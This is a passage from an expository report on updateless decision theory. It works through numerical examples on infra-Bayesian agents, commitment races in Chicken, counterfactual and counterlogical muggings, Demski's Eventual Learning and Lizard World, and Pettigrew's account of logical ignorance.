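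Another experiment introduced a trap. One arm paid out with a probability of 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was risky as Knightian uncertainty. The results below are for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected value.

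| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. That would be consistent with it repeatedly choosing the worse arm, which pays 0.4 less per round on average.

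But both kinds of agent had risky worlds among their hypotheses from the beginning. Although the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the trap, it had already considered the possibility. The experiment therefore shows protection against a bad prior, but not how such an agent would cope with a danger missing from its hypotheses.

If Alice assumes the worst about opponents she hasn't thought of, her worst result is −10 from daring and −1 from swerving. She will therefore always swerve, however unlikely these opponents are, and normal predictors will take advantage of her. Infra-Bayesianism allows a compromise by combining ordinary probabilities with worst-case assumptions. Alice could give unknown opponents a probability of k and assume the worst only about how they behave. This is the same as setting r to 1 in the catch-all example, so she dares if k is below 10%.

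The compromise still assumes that swerving is safe. An opponent she hasn't imagined might punish drivers who swerve, much as No-mega withholds its reward from people who would pay Omega. If the punishment could be as bad as a crash, both actions have the same worst case, so assuming the worst gives her no reason to prefer either. To choose cautiously, she needs to know something about how the possibilities she hasn't imagined could affect her.

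### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

An agent who expects her awareness to grow can also plan how she will react. She might decide that her later discoveries will do more harm than good, and make herself closed-minded before she makes them. She would need one of the three reasons that Macé and colleagues give: the computation required, the risk of adopting beliefs or preferences she does not now endorse, or the way others respond to her.

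Computation matters because an agent may have to reconstruct her prior after every discovery, perhaps with little time to act. But an agent who saves effort by sticking to a plan may miss something obvious. In 2006 the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a game to the program Deep Fritz by overlooking a checkmate in one move. He had first calculated the line that ended in this mistake five moves before he made it, and he said he had rechecked the line many times. Hammond suggests that Kramnik was so fixed on his plan that he failed to revise his picture of the game, though Kramnik could not explain the mistake.

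Odysseus has the second kind of reason. He knows the Sirens' song will make him want to stay, so he tells his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. Alice might also commit in advance if she expects a rival to tell her about crazy drivers but conceal the licensing test. Odysseus knows what the song will do to him, but an agent who expects a discovery she cannot describe has more trouble judging whether it will mislead her or correct a mistake.

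The way others respond is the most important consideration in a commitment race. Macé and colleagues do not model the agent's choice to become closed-minded, since this would mean representing what she believes about her own future beliefs. A rough calculation, original to this report, extends the catch-all example. Let t be the chance that a normal predictor knows how to prompt a discovery that would make Alice swerve. Assume also that an open-minded Alice always recognizes a dangerous unknown opponent in time to swerve. Her options are worth:

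- Closed-minded: −10kr
- Open-minded: −t(1 − k) − kr

If k is 10% and r is 1/2, being closed-minded is worth −0.5 and being open-minded is worth −0.9t − 0.05, so she should close her mind only if t is above 50%. If t is 20%, being open-minded is worth −0.23, less than half the loss from being closed-minded.

It is generous to assume that Alice will recognize a new kind of opponent in time, and if she will often be too late, she has more reason to close her mind. But an agent who assigns no probability to unknown opponents has a k of zero, so the closed-minded policy looks better to her whenever t is above zero. The agents least aware of their own limits would therefore be the quickest to commit to their plans.

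### Commitments with a revision clause

Alice could commit to dare but include a clause that specifies when she may change her mind. This is a compromise between an irrevocable commitment and complete freedom to reconsider. It lets her escape some disastrous commitments. It also keeps some of the deterrent effect of committing, provided her rivals can't easily trigger the clause.

A narrow clause, such as an exception for predictors that a reliable test shows to be crazy, is hard for rivals to trigger but covers only the types of opponent she has already thought of. A broad clause could let her revise the plan after any discovery that would have changed it at time 0. This covers possibilities she can't name, but it amounts to open-minded updatelessness and is just as exploitable. One sympathetic reader of Macé and colleagues concluded that an open-minded agent can't really commit her future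 self at all.

Alice could also keep the broad clause but penalize herself for using it. In another example original to this report, she deposits a bond worth 1 with a third party and forfeits it if she swerves, so she now loses 2 by yielding. After discovering crazy predictors, she therefore yields only if she thinks she should have assigned them a probability above 20%. The threshold for an open-minded agent without a bond would be 10%. The table compares her average payoffs in two situations. In the first, only 1% of predictors are crazy, but a rival has led her to estimate 15%. In the second, half are crazy and she estimates this correctly.

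| Type of commitment | 1% crazy, estimate of 15% | 50% crazy, estimate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | −0.1 | −5 |
| Open-minded with a bond | −0.1 | −2 |
| Open-minded without a bond | −1 | −1 |

The bond protects her from a moderate error in her estimate and still lets her yield when crashes would be common. It hurts her if the chance of a crash is 15% and she knows it, because she then dares and averages −1.5, while without the bond she would have yielded and got −1. It also fails against a rival who can push her estimate above 20%, because she then yields and loses the bond as well.

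Someone must decide whether a discovery meets the terms of the clause. If Alice decides, a rival only has to persuade her. Odysseus avoids this problem because his crew, with wax in their ears, cannot hear him plead. Alice could likewise leave the decision to an arbiter, but the arbiter would need to understand a discovery that neither of them foresaw. The rival could also try to mislead the arbiter instead.

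A clause also makes her policy harder to predict. If the clause is vague, a normal predictor may wrongly conclude that she would swerve, and so choose to dare. This is as bad for her as if the predictor had failed to notice her commitment, so daring is no longer worthwhile for her if more than one in ten normal predictors misread the clause.

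## Which observations and calculations should still change its choices?

An open-minded agent revises its plan when it thinks of something new, but it still judges its policies as though it did not know facts that its prior already covered, such as how a coin landed. Abram Demski argues that this can also lead it to choose badly, because it may keep making sacrifices for possibilities it ruled out long ago. An agent may understand a mathematical claim and still need a long calculation to find out whether it is true, so a theory of updateless choice also has to cover what the agent learns by thinking.

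### Paying for the same coin every week

In the weekly mugging from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the agent gives up $100 a week for a counterfactual $10,000, always because of the same coin toss. From the prior, the expected value of paying is (0.5 × −$100) + (0.5 × $10,000) = $4,950 a week. This value never changes, so an updateless agent pays for as long as Omega asks, handing over about $52,000 in ten years.

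Demski assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the agent, apart from a discount on later payments that keeps the total finite. Paying in only some weeks is an intermediate policy, so it cannot beat always paying. The repeated game is therefore equivalent to a single mugging with larger stakes. One commenter compared the repeated game to a mugger who comes once and asks for a standing order.

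Someone who would accept the single mugging may be content to pay forever. Demski's deeper concern is how the agent came to have the right prior. Decision theorists usually specify a problem's probabilities and give the agent a matching prior. A real agent has to learn that Omega exists, tells the truth and predicts well, so it must start with a prior that covers many other worlds. An updateful agent can act once it has enough evidence about which world it is in, but an updateless agent must also have nothing else in its prior that outweighs what it has learned.

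### Lizard World

Demski illustrates this with Lizard World. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of finding itself there and a 50% chance of finding itself on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they give a reward worth $20,000 to anyone whose policy is to choose updatefully everywhere else. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega offers it a single mugging with a $10,000 prize. The policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and the policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000. The agent therefore refuses, even though it knows it is on Earth and will never receive the lizards' reward.

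Making Lizard World improbable does not solve the problem if the reward can be large enough. At a probability of one in a million, a reward worth $5 billion still makes the agent refuse. Open-mindedness does not help either. The agent has known about the lizards all along, so EA-OMU gives it no reason to revise its plan.

Some commenters thought Demski had exaggerated the danger, because for every world that rewards some behaviour, a broad prior may contain another that punishes it. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out in a prior that nobody had designed for that purpose. Another commenter pointed out that an updateful agent has a similar problem, since it might avoid apples all its life in the hope that a god would reward it after death. Demski replied that updateless agents have this problem as well as their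 own. The agent's observations on Earth may never rule out a reward after death. Finding itself on Earth does rule out Lizard World, but an updateless agent, unlike an updateful one, still takes Lizard World into account when it chooses.

### Two conditions for learning

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what the prior would become if the agent updated on its first n observations. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* defines two ways in which an agent might be both updateless and able to learn:

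- **Eventual Learning.** At each time t, the agent follows the best policy according to P_f(t), where f(t) increases over time without limit.
- **Learning-UDT.** For every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.

An agent could satisfy the first condition by updating on everything a year late. It would pay Omega for the first 52 weeks after the coin toss and then stop, having lost $5,200. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have received $520,000. Judged from the prior and ignoring discounting, this policy is worth $257,400, so the agent gains a lot from being updateless without paying forever. If Omega instead tossed a new coin every week, the agent would not yet have updated on the latest coin when Omega asked for money, so it would keep paying. The agent would also stop deferring to the lizards after a year on Earth.

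Eventual Learning does not determine how long the delay should be. An agent with no delay satisfies it and is updateful. Demski has slower learning in mind, so that an agent facing many muggings with separate coins would learn to pay.

Learning-UDT is more demanding because it also applies to the original prior P₀. No agent can satisfy it in the weekly mugging, because paying every week is better under P₀, while refusing every week is better under P₁, which includes the coin's result. An agent can therefore meet the condition only if its actions in one branch do not keep affecting another forever.

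Demski compares this restriction to a common assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this about the real world, but an agent cannot sensibly explore if any experiment might kill it. He leaves open whether a prior can be rich enough for an agent to learn about counterfactual muggings and still satisfy Learning-UDT.

### Does learning mean ignoring good reasons?

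Demski has an imaginary Bayesian raise the main objection. An updateless agent gives up what looks best in its own branch only when it gains enough in another, which is a good reason to do so. Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore that reason once the agent is old enough. By its own prior, the agent would do better by committing never to learn this way. Learning-UDT avoids this problem by restricting the prior, but if the world really can contain endless muggings, the restriction amounts to advising the agent to be deluded. Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out such muggings.

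Demski replies that a gain in another branch is a good reason only if the agent should trust the prior that makes it look like a gain. The Bayesian answers that the agent has to trust its prior, because that is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski objects that the prior is the most accurate only in comparison with beliefs the agent can write out in full. For instance, a woman can trust a better-informed friend's probabilities, or the ones she will have next year, without knowing what they are. She might plan to treat them as evidence when she learns them, but they could be too complex for her to represent all the forms they might take.

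In another of Demski's examples, people are designing an updateless AI. They know exactly what humans value, but they have two candidates for the prior that humans really hold, and only the AI will be able to work out which is correct. If the AI gave each candidate equal weight forever, the result would be a catastrophe, judged by the correct prior. The designers would want the AI to find out which prior was correct and then use only that one. Demski thinks we are in the same position with our own priors, since we are still working out which beliefs we endorse.

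One commenter replied that an ordinary updateless agent could already do this by adopting the policy "find out, then act on the answer". Demski agreed that this works in simple cases. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to two worlds. Rainbows are valuable in the first, where filling the universe with them is worth 100, and puppies are valuable in the second, where filling the universe with them is worth 90. If the value under each hypothesis depends only on what happens in that hypothesis's world, the AI's best policy is to find out which world it is in and produce what is valuable there.

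He then considered what he calls "nosy neighbors", hypotheses on which things that happen in one world matter just as much in the other. For example, if rainbows are valuable at all, then rainbows in the puppy world count too. The policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Only one's own world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Produce what is valuable in the actual world | 95 | 95 |
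| Always produce rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always produce puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Produce what is valuable in the other world | 0 | 95 |

In the second case, the AI produces rainbows even after learning that it is in the puppy world. Demski accepts that such hypotheses may not make sense, but he thinks a broad prior will contain a lot of nonsense that an agent will find hard to exclude without learning.

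This reply gives an agent good reason to act on what it learns about which prior to hold. It does less to justify Eventual Learning, which also requires the agent to act on how a fair coin landed. In the weekly mugging, nobody doubts that one half was the right probability for the coin, so discovering a better prior would not make the agent stop paying. To stop, it must eventually give up its interest in a branch whose probability it had right.

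### How Demski's version goes further

Macé and colleagues have the agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities, and they would like it to do the same when it finds better principles for setting priors. Either change gives the agent a different view of what it should have believed at time 0. Eventual Learning, by contrast, moves time 0 forward. Under Eventual Learning, even an agent that had thought of every possibility and found the right principles would eventually choose as though it had always known the coin's result.

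The difference could affect how Alice bargains. Suppose she knows about both types of predictor and gives crazy ones a probability of 5%. Under EA-OMU, she dares even after seeing the predictor dare. In a single round of Chicken, she would do the same if she updated a year late. But in a standoff where each side can hold out for years, an Alice who updates a year late would eventually take the predictor's daring into account, conclude that it will never yield, and give way. A normal predictor that foresees this only has to hold out for longer than a year. A longer delay would protect her better, but she would also spend longer making sacrifices for possibilities she has ruled out.

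A commenter objected more generally that whatever an agent updates on, including which prior it endorses, another agent could exploit that updating. The commenter saw no general way to tell safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski was willing to assume that others would not punish such updates, provided that the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when they did. He hoped that an agent could accept some muggings and refuse others, and so get part of the benefit of each.

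### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski credits Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor with a proposal that might produce this mixture. The agent treats the hypotheses in its prior as parties that have to agree on a policy, using a method such as Nash bargaining. The result is still the best policy under some prior, but the weights in that prior now depend on the bargain, so the two sides of a fair coin need not get one half each.

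For example, suppose that Omega will ask for $100 five times because of the same toss, and that the agent starts with $500. If the two branches bargain over their final wealth, and each would end up with nothing if they failed to agree, Nash bargaining selects the policy with the highest product:

| Payments | Wealth in the winning branch | Wealth in the losing branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
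| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent therefore pays twice and then refuses. Each payment gains the winning branch $10,000 and costs the other $100, so an agent that maximized its expected dollars would find two payments as good as five only if it gave the winning branch a weight of 1/101. Under the bargain, then, the agent acts as though the coin had only about a 1% chance of landing on the winning side.

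The agent's choice depends heavily on what is assumed to happen without an agreement. If each branch would keep its $500, the losing branch would have no reason to agree to any payment, so the agent would never pay. Demski recognizes that the losing branch gets nothing in return in an isolated mugging. He imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain between hypotheses and admits that the analysis is hand-wavy.

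The proposal might also deal with Lizard World, where the lizards want the agent to behave their way in every other world. A fair bargain might include few concessions to this hypothesis because the lizards demand so much. Demski has not shown this and lists it among the open problems.

### A mugging on a digit of pi

Readers who would pay every time in the coin version may feel differently about what Demski calls a counterlogical mugging, in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Martín Soto discusses a version with the trillionth digit. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even and, if it is odd, pays $1,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100. An agent that has not calculated the digit can give each answer a probability of one half, so paying is worth $450, as it was with the coin. One commenter was willing to pay every week in the coin version but leaned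 towards never paying in the digit version, because if the digit is even, a world in which it is odd and Omega pays would contradict itself.

Demski finds the offer less compelling the closer the digit is to the beginning of pi. Most people know that pi starts 3.14, so few would give up $100 because Omega would have rewarded them if the first decimal digit had been 2. They may never have had a prior that left that digit uncertain.

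Soto uses the example to describe a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. If the agent calculates the digit and acts on the result, it will refuse to pay when the digit is even, so it forfeits the prize when the digit is odd. If it ignores the result, it keeps the advantage with Omega but cannot use the digit for anything else. Suppose that a quiz host will also offer it $2,000 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even. A guess is worth $1,000 on average. Before the agent does the calculation, its options are worth:

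| Where the agent uses the digit | Omega | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Nowhere | $450 | $1,000 | $1,450 |
| Only in the quiz | $450 | $2,000 | $2,450 |

The agent should use the digit only in the quiz. As Soto points out, it could commit to this if it knew exactly which situations it would face. Usually it doesn't, and it may not even know which facts it could learn. Limited awareness therefore turns an easy choice into a trade-off, because the agent has to decide whether to use a fact in situations it has not yet thought of.

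Infinitely many theories fall between acting on every fact and acting on none, each updateless about some things and not others. Soto is unsure which would do best in the long run. He compares a fully updateless agent to a gambler who maximizes expected winnings and so tends to go broke sooner than a more cautious one. But an agent that updates on too much may lose its resources to others who exploit it.

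### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers proposed that an agent should update on its calculations but not on its observations. It would then pay when a mugging depends on a coin flip, but refuse when it depends on a digit the agent has worked out. The reader thought such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and could still cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb-like problems that are common in real life. It would lose out in counterlogical muggings, but these seemed rare to the reader, who added that an agent expecting many of them could bind itself in advance or build another agent to deal with them.

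A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly held that agents should follow their prior about physics but learn about logic. The commenter believed that a formal version of this view would imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

The rule works well for Alice in some cases. Suppose she has thought of an argument about where predictors come from, and is 60% confident that it is sound. If it is sound, she should give crazy predictors a probability of 5%, and if it isn't, 20%. If she doesn't check the argument, she uses the weighted average, 11%, and plans to swerve, which is worth −1. If she checks it first, she can plan to dare when it is sound and swerve when it isn't, which is worth (0.6 × −0.5) + (0.4 × −1) = −0.7. She acts on the calculation but still ignores the predictor's move, so she keeps her advantage over normal predictors.

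The rule does nothing about Lizard World, which the agent rules out by observation. It also depends on telling the two kinds of evidence apart. Soto doubts this is always possible, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied any sharp boundary between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on experience.

One way to separate observations from calculations is by where the information comes from. Whatever arrives through the agent's senses is an observation, and whatever it works out internally is a calculation. This rule is clear enough, but it has odd results. An agent that reads the trillionth digit of pi on a screen has made an observation, so it should pay Omega, but if it works out the same digit itself, it should refuse. In the mugging, the agent may even learn the digit from Omega, which would count as an observation.

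Another commenter drew the boundary between mathematical facts and facts about which world the agent is in. With unlimited computing power, an agent could settle any question about pi without looking at the world, but it could not work out which of several consistent worlds it was in. On this version, the digit is a mathematical fact however the agent learns it. But a predictor may itself be a program. If Alice knows its code, whether it will dare is also a mathematical fact, so the rule would have her swerve when she sees it dare, and a normal predictor would exploit her. The problem is especially serious in Dai's original theory, which treats the whole physical world as a program. An agent that knew which program it was in could regard everything that happened afterwards as the result of a calculation.

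Soto also objects that the rule may work only if everyone follows it. He would be willing to forgo the advantages of ignoring certain calculations if he were sure that all other agents would do so too. But they may start with different priors, and some may commit before they have thought enough to agree. He does not think it very likely that superintelligences would all converge on such a rule, though he expects almost all deliberation to be mostly safe.

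The reader was willing to accept some losses to agents that did not follow the rule. Soto's suggestion that everyone must agree may be too strong. For example, if Alice checks her argument about where predictors come from, no rival gains just because another agent would have left it unchecked. The danger of such losses is greatest for calculations about what a particular opponent will do.

### Races in the order of reasoning

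Kokotajlo was already worried about such calculations in *The Commitment Races problem*. No real agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so before it commits, it has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other programs will do. He expects the pressure to commit early to be most intense in acausal bargaining, in which agents never communicate but each works out how the other would behave. Others may then base their decisions on the agent's thoughts, so the agent can't bluff and has a reason to commit before thinking further.

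When Macé and colleagues published their proposal, Kokotajlo asked whether this problem would recur. An agent may judge its policies by a reconstructed prior that leaves out its empirical evidence, but that prior still reflects what the agent has worked out so far. Agents could therefore race to commit before they work things out instead of before they observe things. Kokotajlo allowed that ending the race to commit before observing might still be progress.

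Updating on calculations does not end the race, as Carol's drive towards Bob shows. If Bob has resolved to dare without letting any calculation about Carol affect his choice, the rule makes her swerve once she works this out, whereas resolving earlier to dare might have made him yield. She therefore has a reason to avoid thinking, or to bind herself before she starts, contrary to what Soto's reader hoped. If every agent followed the rule, nobody would act like Bob, but the first agent to break it could gain.

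Macé and colleagues answered that open-mindedness is meant for agents that have to build up their hypotheses over time, but they accepted that it leaves a gap in mathematics. If an agent first hears of a mathematical claim and sees its proof at the same moment, it should ask how probable the claim would have seemed at time 0 without the proof, but nobody has a satisfactory account of how to set such probabilities. They regarded this as a problem for every theory that needs a prior over mathematical claims, not just theirs.

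### Theorems the agent has not thought of

Standard Bayesian theory does not allow such a prior, because it requires every agent to give logical truths a probability of 1. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, removes this requirement by developing an idea that Ian Hacking published in 1967. A world is "personally possible" for someone if nothing she has experienced or worked out has ruled it out, even if the world is logically impossible. Until she calculates the trillionth digit of pi, worlds in which it is odd and worlds in which it is even are both personally possible for her. Her probabilities must be a weighted average of the truth values that claims have in her personally possible worlds, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

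Suppose an agent considers three sentences, A, B and C, and C means "A or B". If she hasn't noticed this, she can assign them any combination of probabilities, including one that makes C less likely than A. Once she notices it, C must be at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than the sum of the two. If she then finds that A and B can't both be true, the probability of C must equal that sum.

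The rule therefore lets an agent be uncertain about mathematics without being irrational, but it leaves her a lot of freedom in the probabilities she assigns. Before she has worked anything out, she may give the trillionth digit a 50% or a 5% chance of being odd. Paying Omega is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the rule allows her either to pay or to refuse.

Pettigrew distinguishes two ways of learning a logical fact. An agent may learn that a sentence she already had in mind is true, and then she conditionalizes as usual. She may also rule out some worlds directly, without having had in mind a sentence that describes what she learned. In that case, she assigns weights to the worlds so that they match her old probabilities, removes the worlds she has ruled out, and rescales the remaining weights.

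For example, suppose her probabilities are 1/4 for A, 2/3 for B and 3/4 for "A or B". These imply weights of 2/12 for both being true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If she discovers that A and B can't both be true, she removes the 2/12 for both and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. Her probabilities are then 1/10 for A, 6/10 for B and 7/10 for "A or B".

This method works because her old worlds already differed over whether A and B could be true together. But when she first thinks of a theorem, each of her old worlds splits into one where the theorem is true and one where it is false, and her old probabilities do not determine how to divide the weight between them. The tenant faced the same gap when she first thought of interest rates. A proof of the theorem then removes all the worlds where it is false. An agent that follows EA-OMU should take account of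 the split but not the proof, so she has to say how she would have divided the weight without the proof.

A new argument can matter even when it connects only familiar claims. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published his theory of gravity. The discovery that his equations implied the anomaly supported the theory, although it was not a new observation. In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed treating "the theory implies the anomaly" as a separate claim with its own probability. A scientist who has never considered that claim is like someone who has not thought of a theorem.

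Alice's choice can depend on what she should have worked out by time 0. Suppose she has never thought of the argument about where predictors come from, and someone now shows it to her with a proof that it is sound. If her reconstructed prior should include the proof, she gives crazy predictors a probability of 5% and dares. If it should include only the argument, and she thinks she would have been 60% confident in it, she gives them 11% and swerves.

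Pettigrew offers a way to decide when ignorance of logic is a fault. He uses the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that an agent should never expect free information to make its decisions worse. Reasoning takes time and effort, so an agent should do it only if it expects its decisions to improve enough to justify them. A logic teacher who is unsure of a simple law may therefore be irrational, while a first-year student with the same doubt is not. An agent that could reason without any time or effort should know every logical truth.

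Pettigrew does not discuss updatelessness, but his test suggests that "the prior she should have held at time 0" could mean a prior that reflects the calculations worth making by then. This would explain why the early digits of pi make a poor basis for a mugging, since learning them takes almost no effort, while the trillionth digit makes a better one. It would also give Alice an answer when she had already thought of the argument. Checking it raises her expected payoff from −1 to −0.7, so she should have checked it if the effort would have reduced her payoff by less than 0.3.

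The test is less helpful if she had never thought of the argument. She could not have judged at time 0 whether it was worth checking, and to judge that now, she needs the 60% probability she would have given it then.

Good's theorem also assumes that acquiring information does not affect what the agent's options are worth. That assumption fails when others respond to what the agent will do with the information. If Bob is more likely to dare when he foresees that Carol will think about him, she must count this as a disadvantage of thinking about him. An agent in a commitment race could therefore pass Pettigrew's test while refusing to think about its rivals, the behaviour that worried Kokotajlo.
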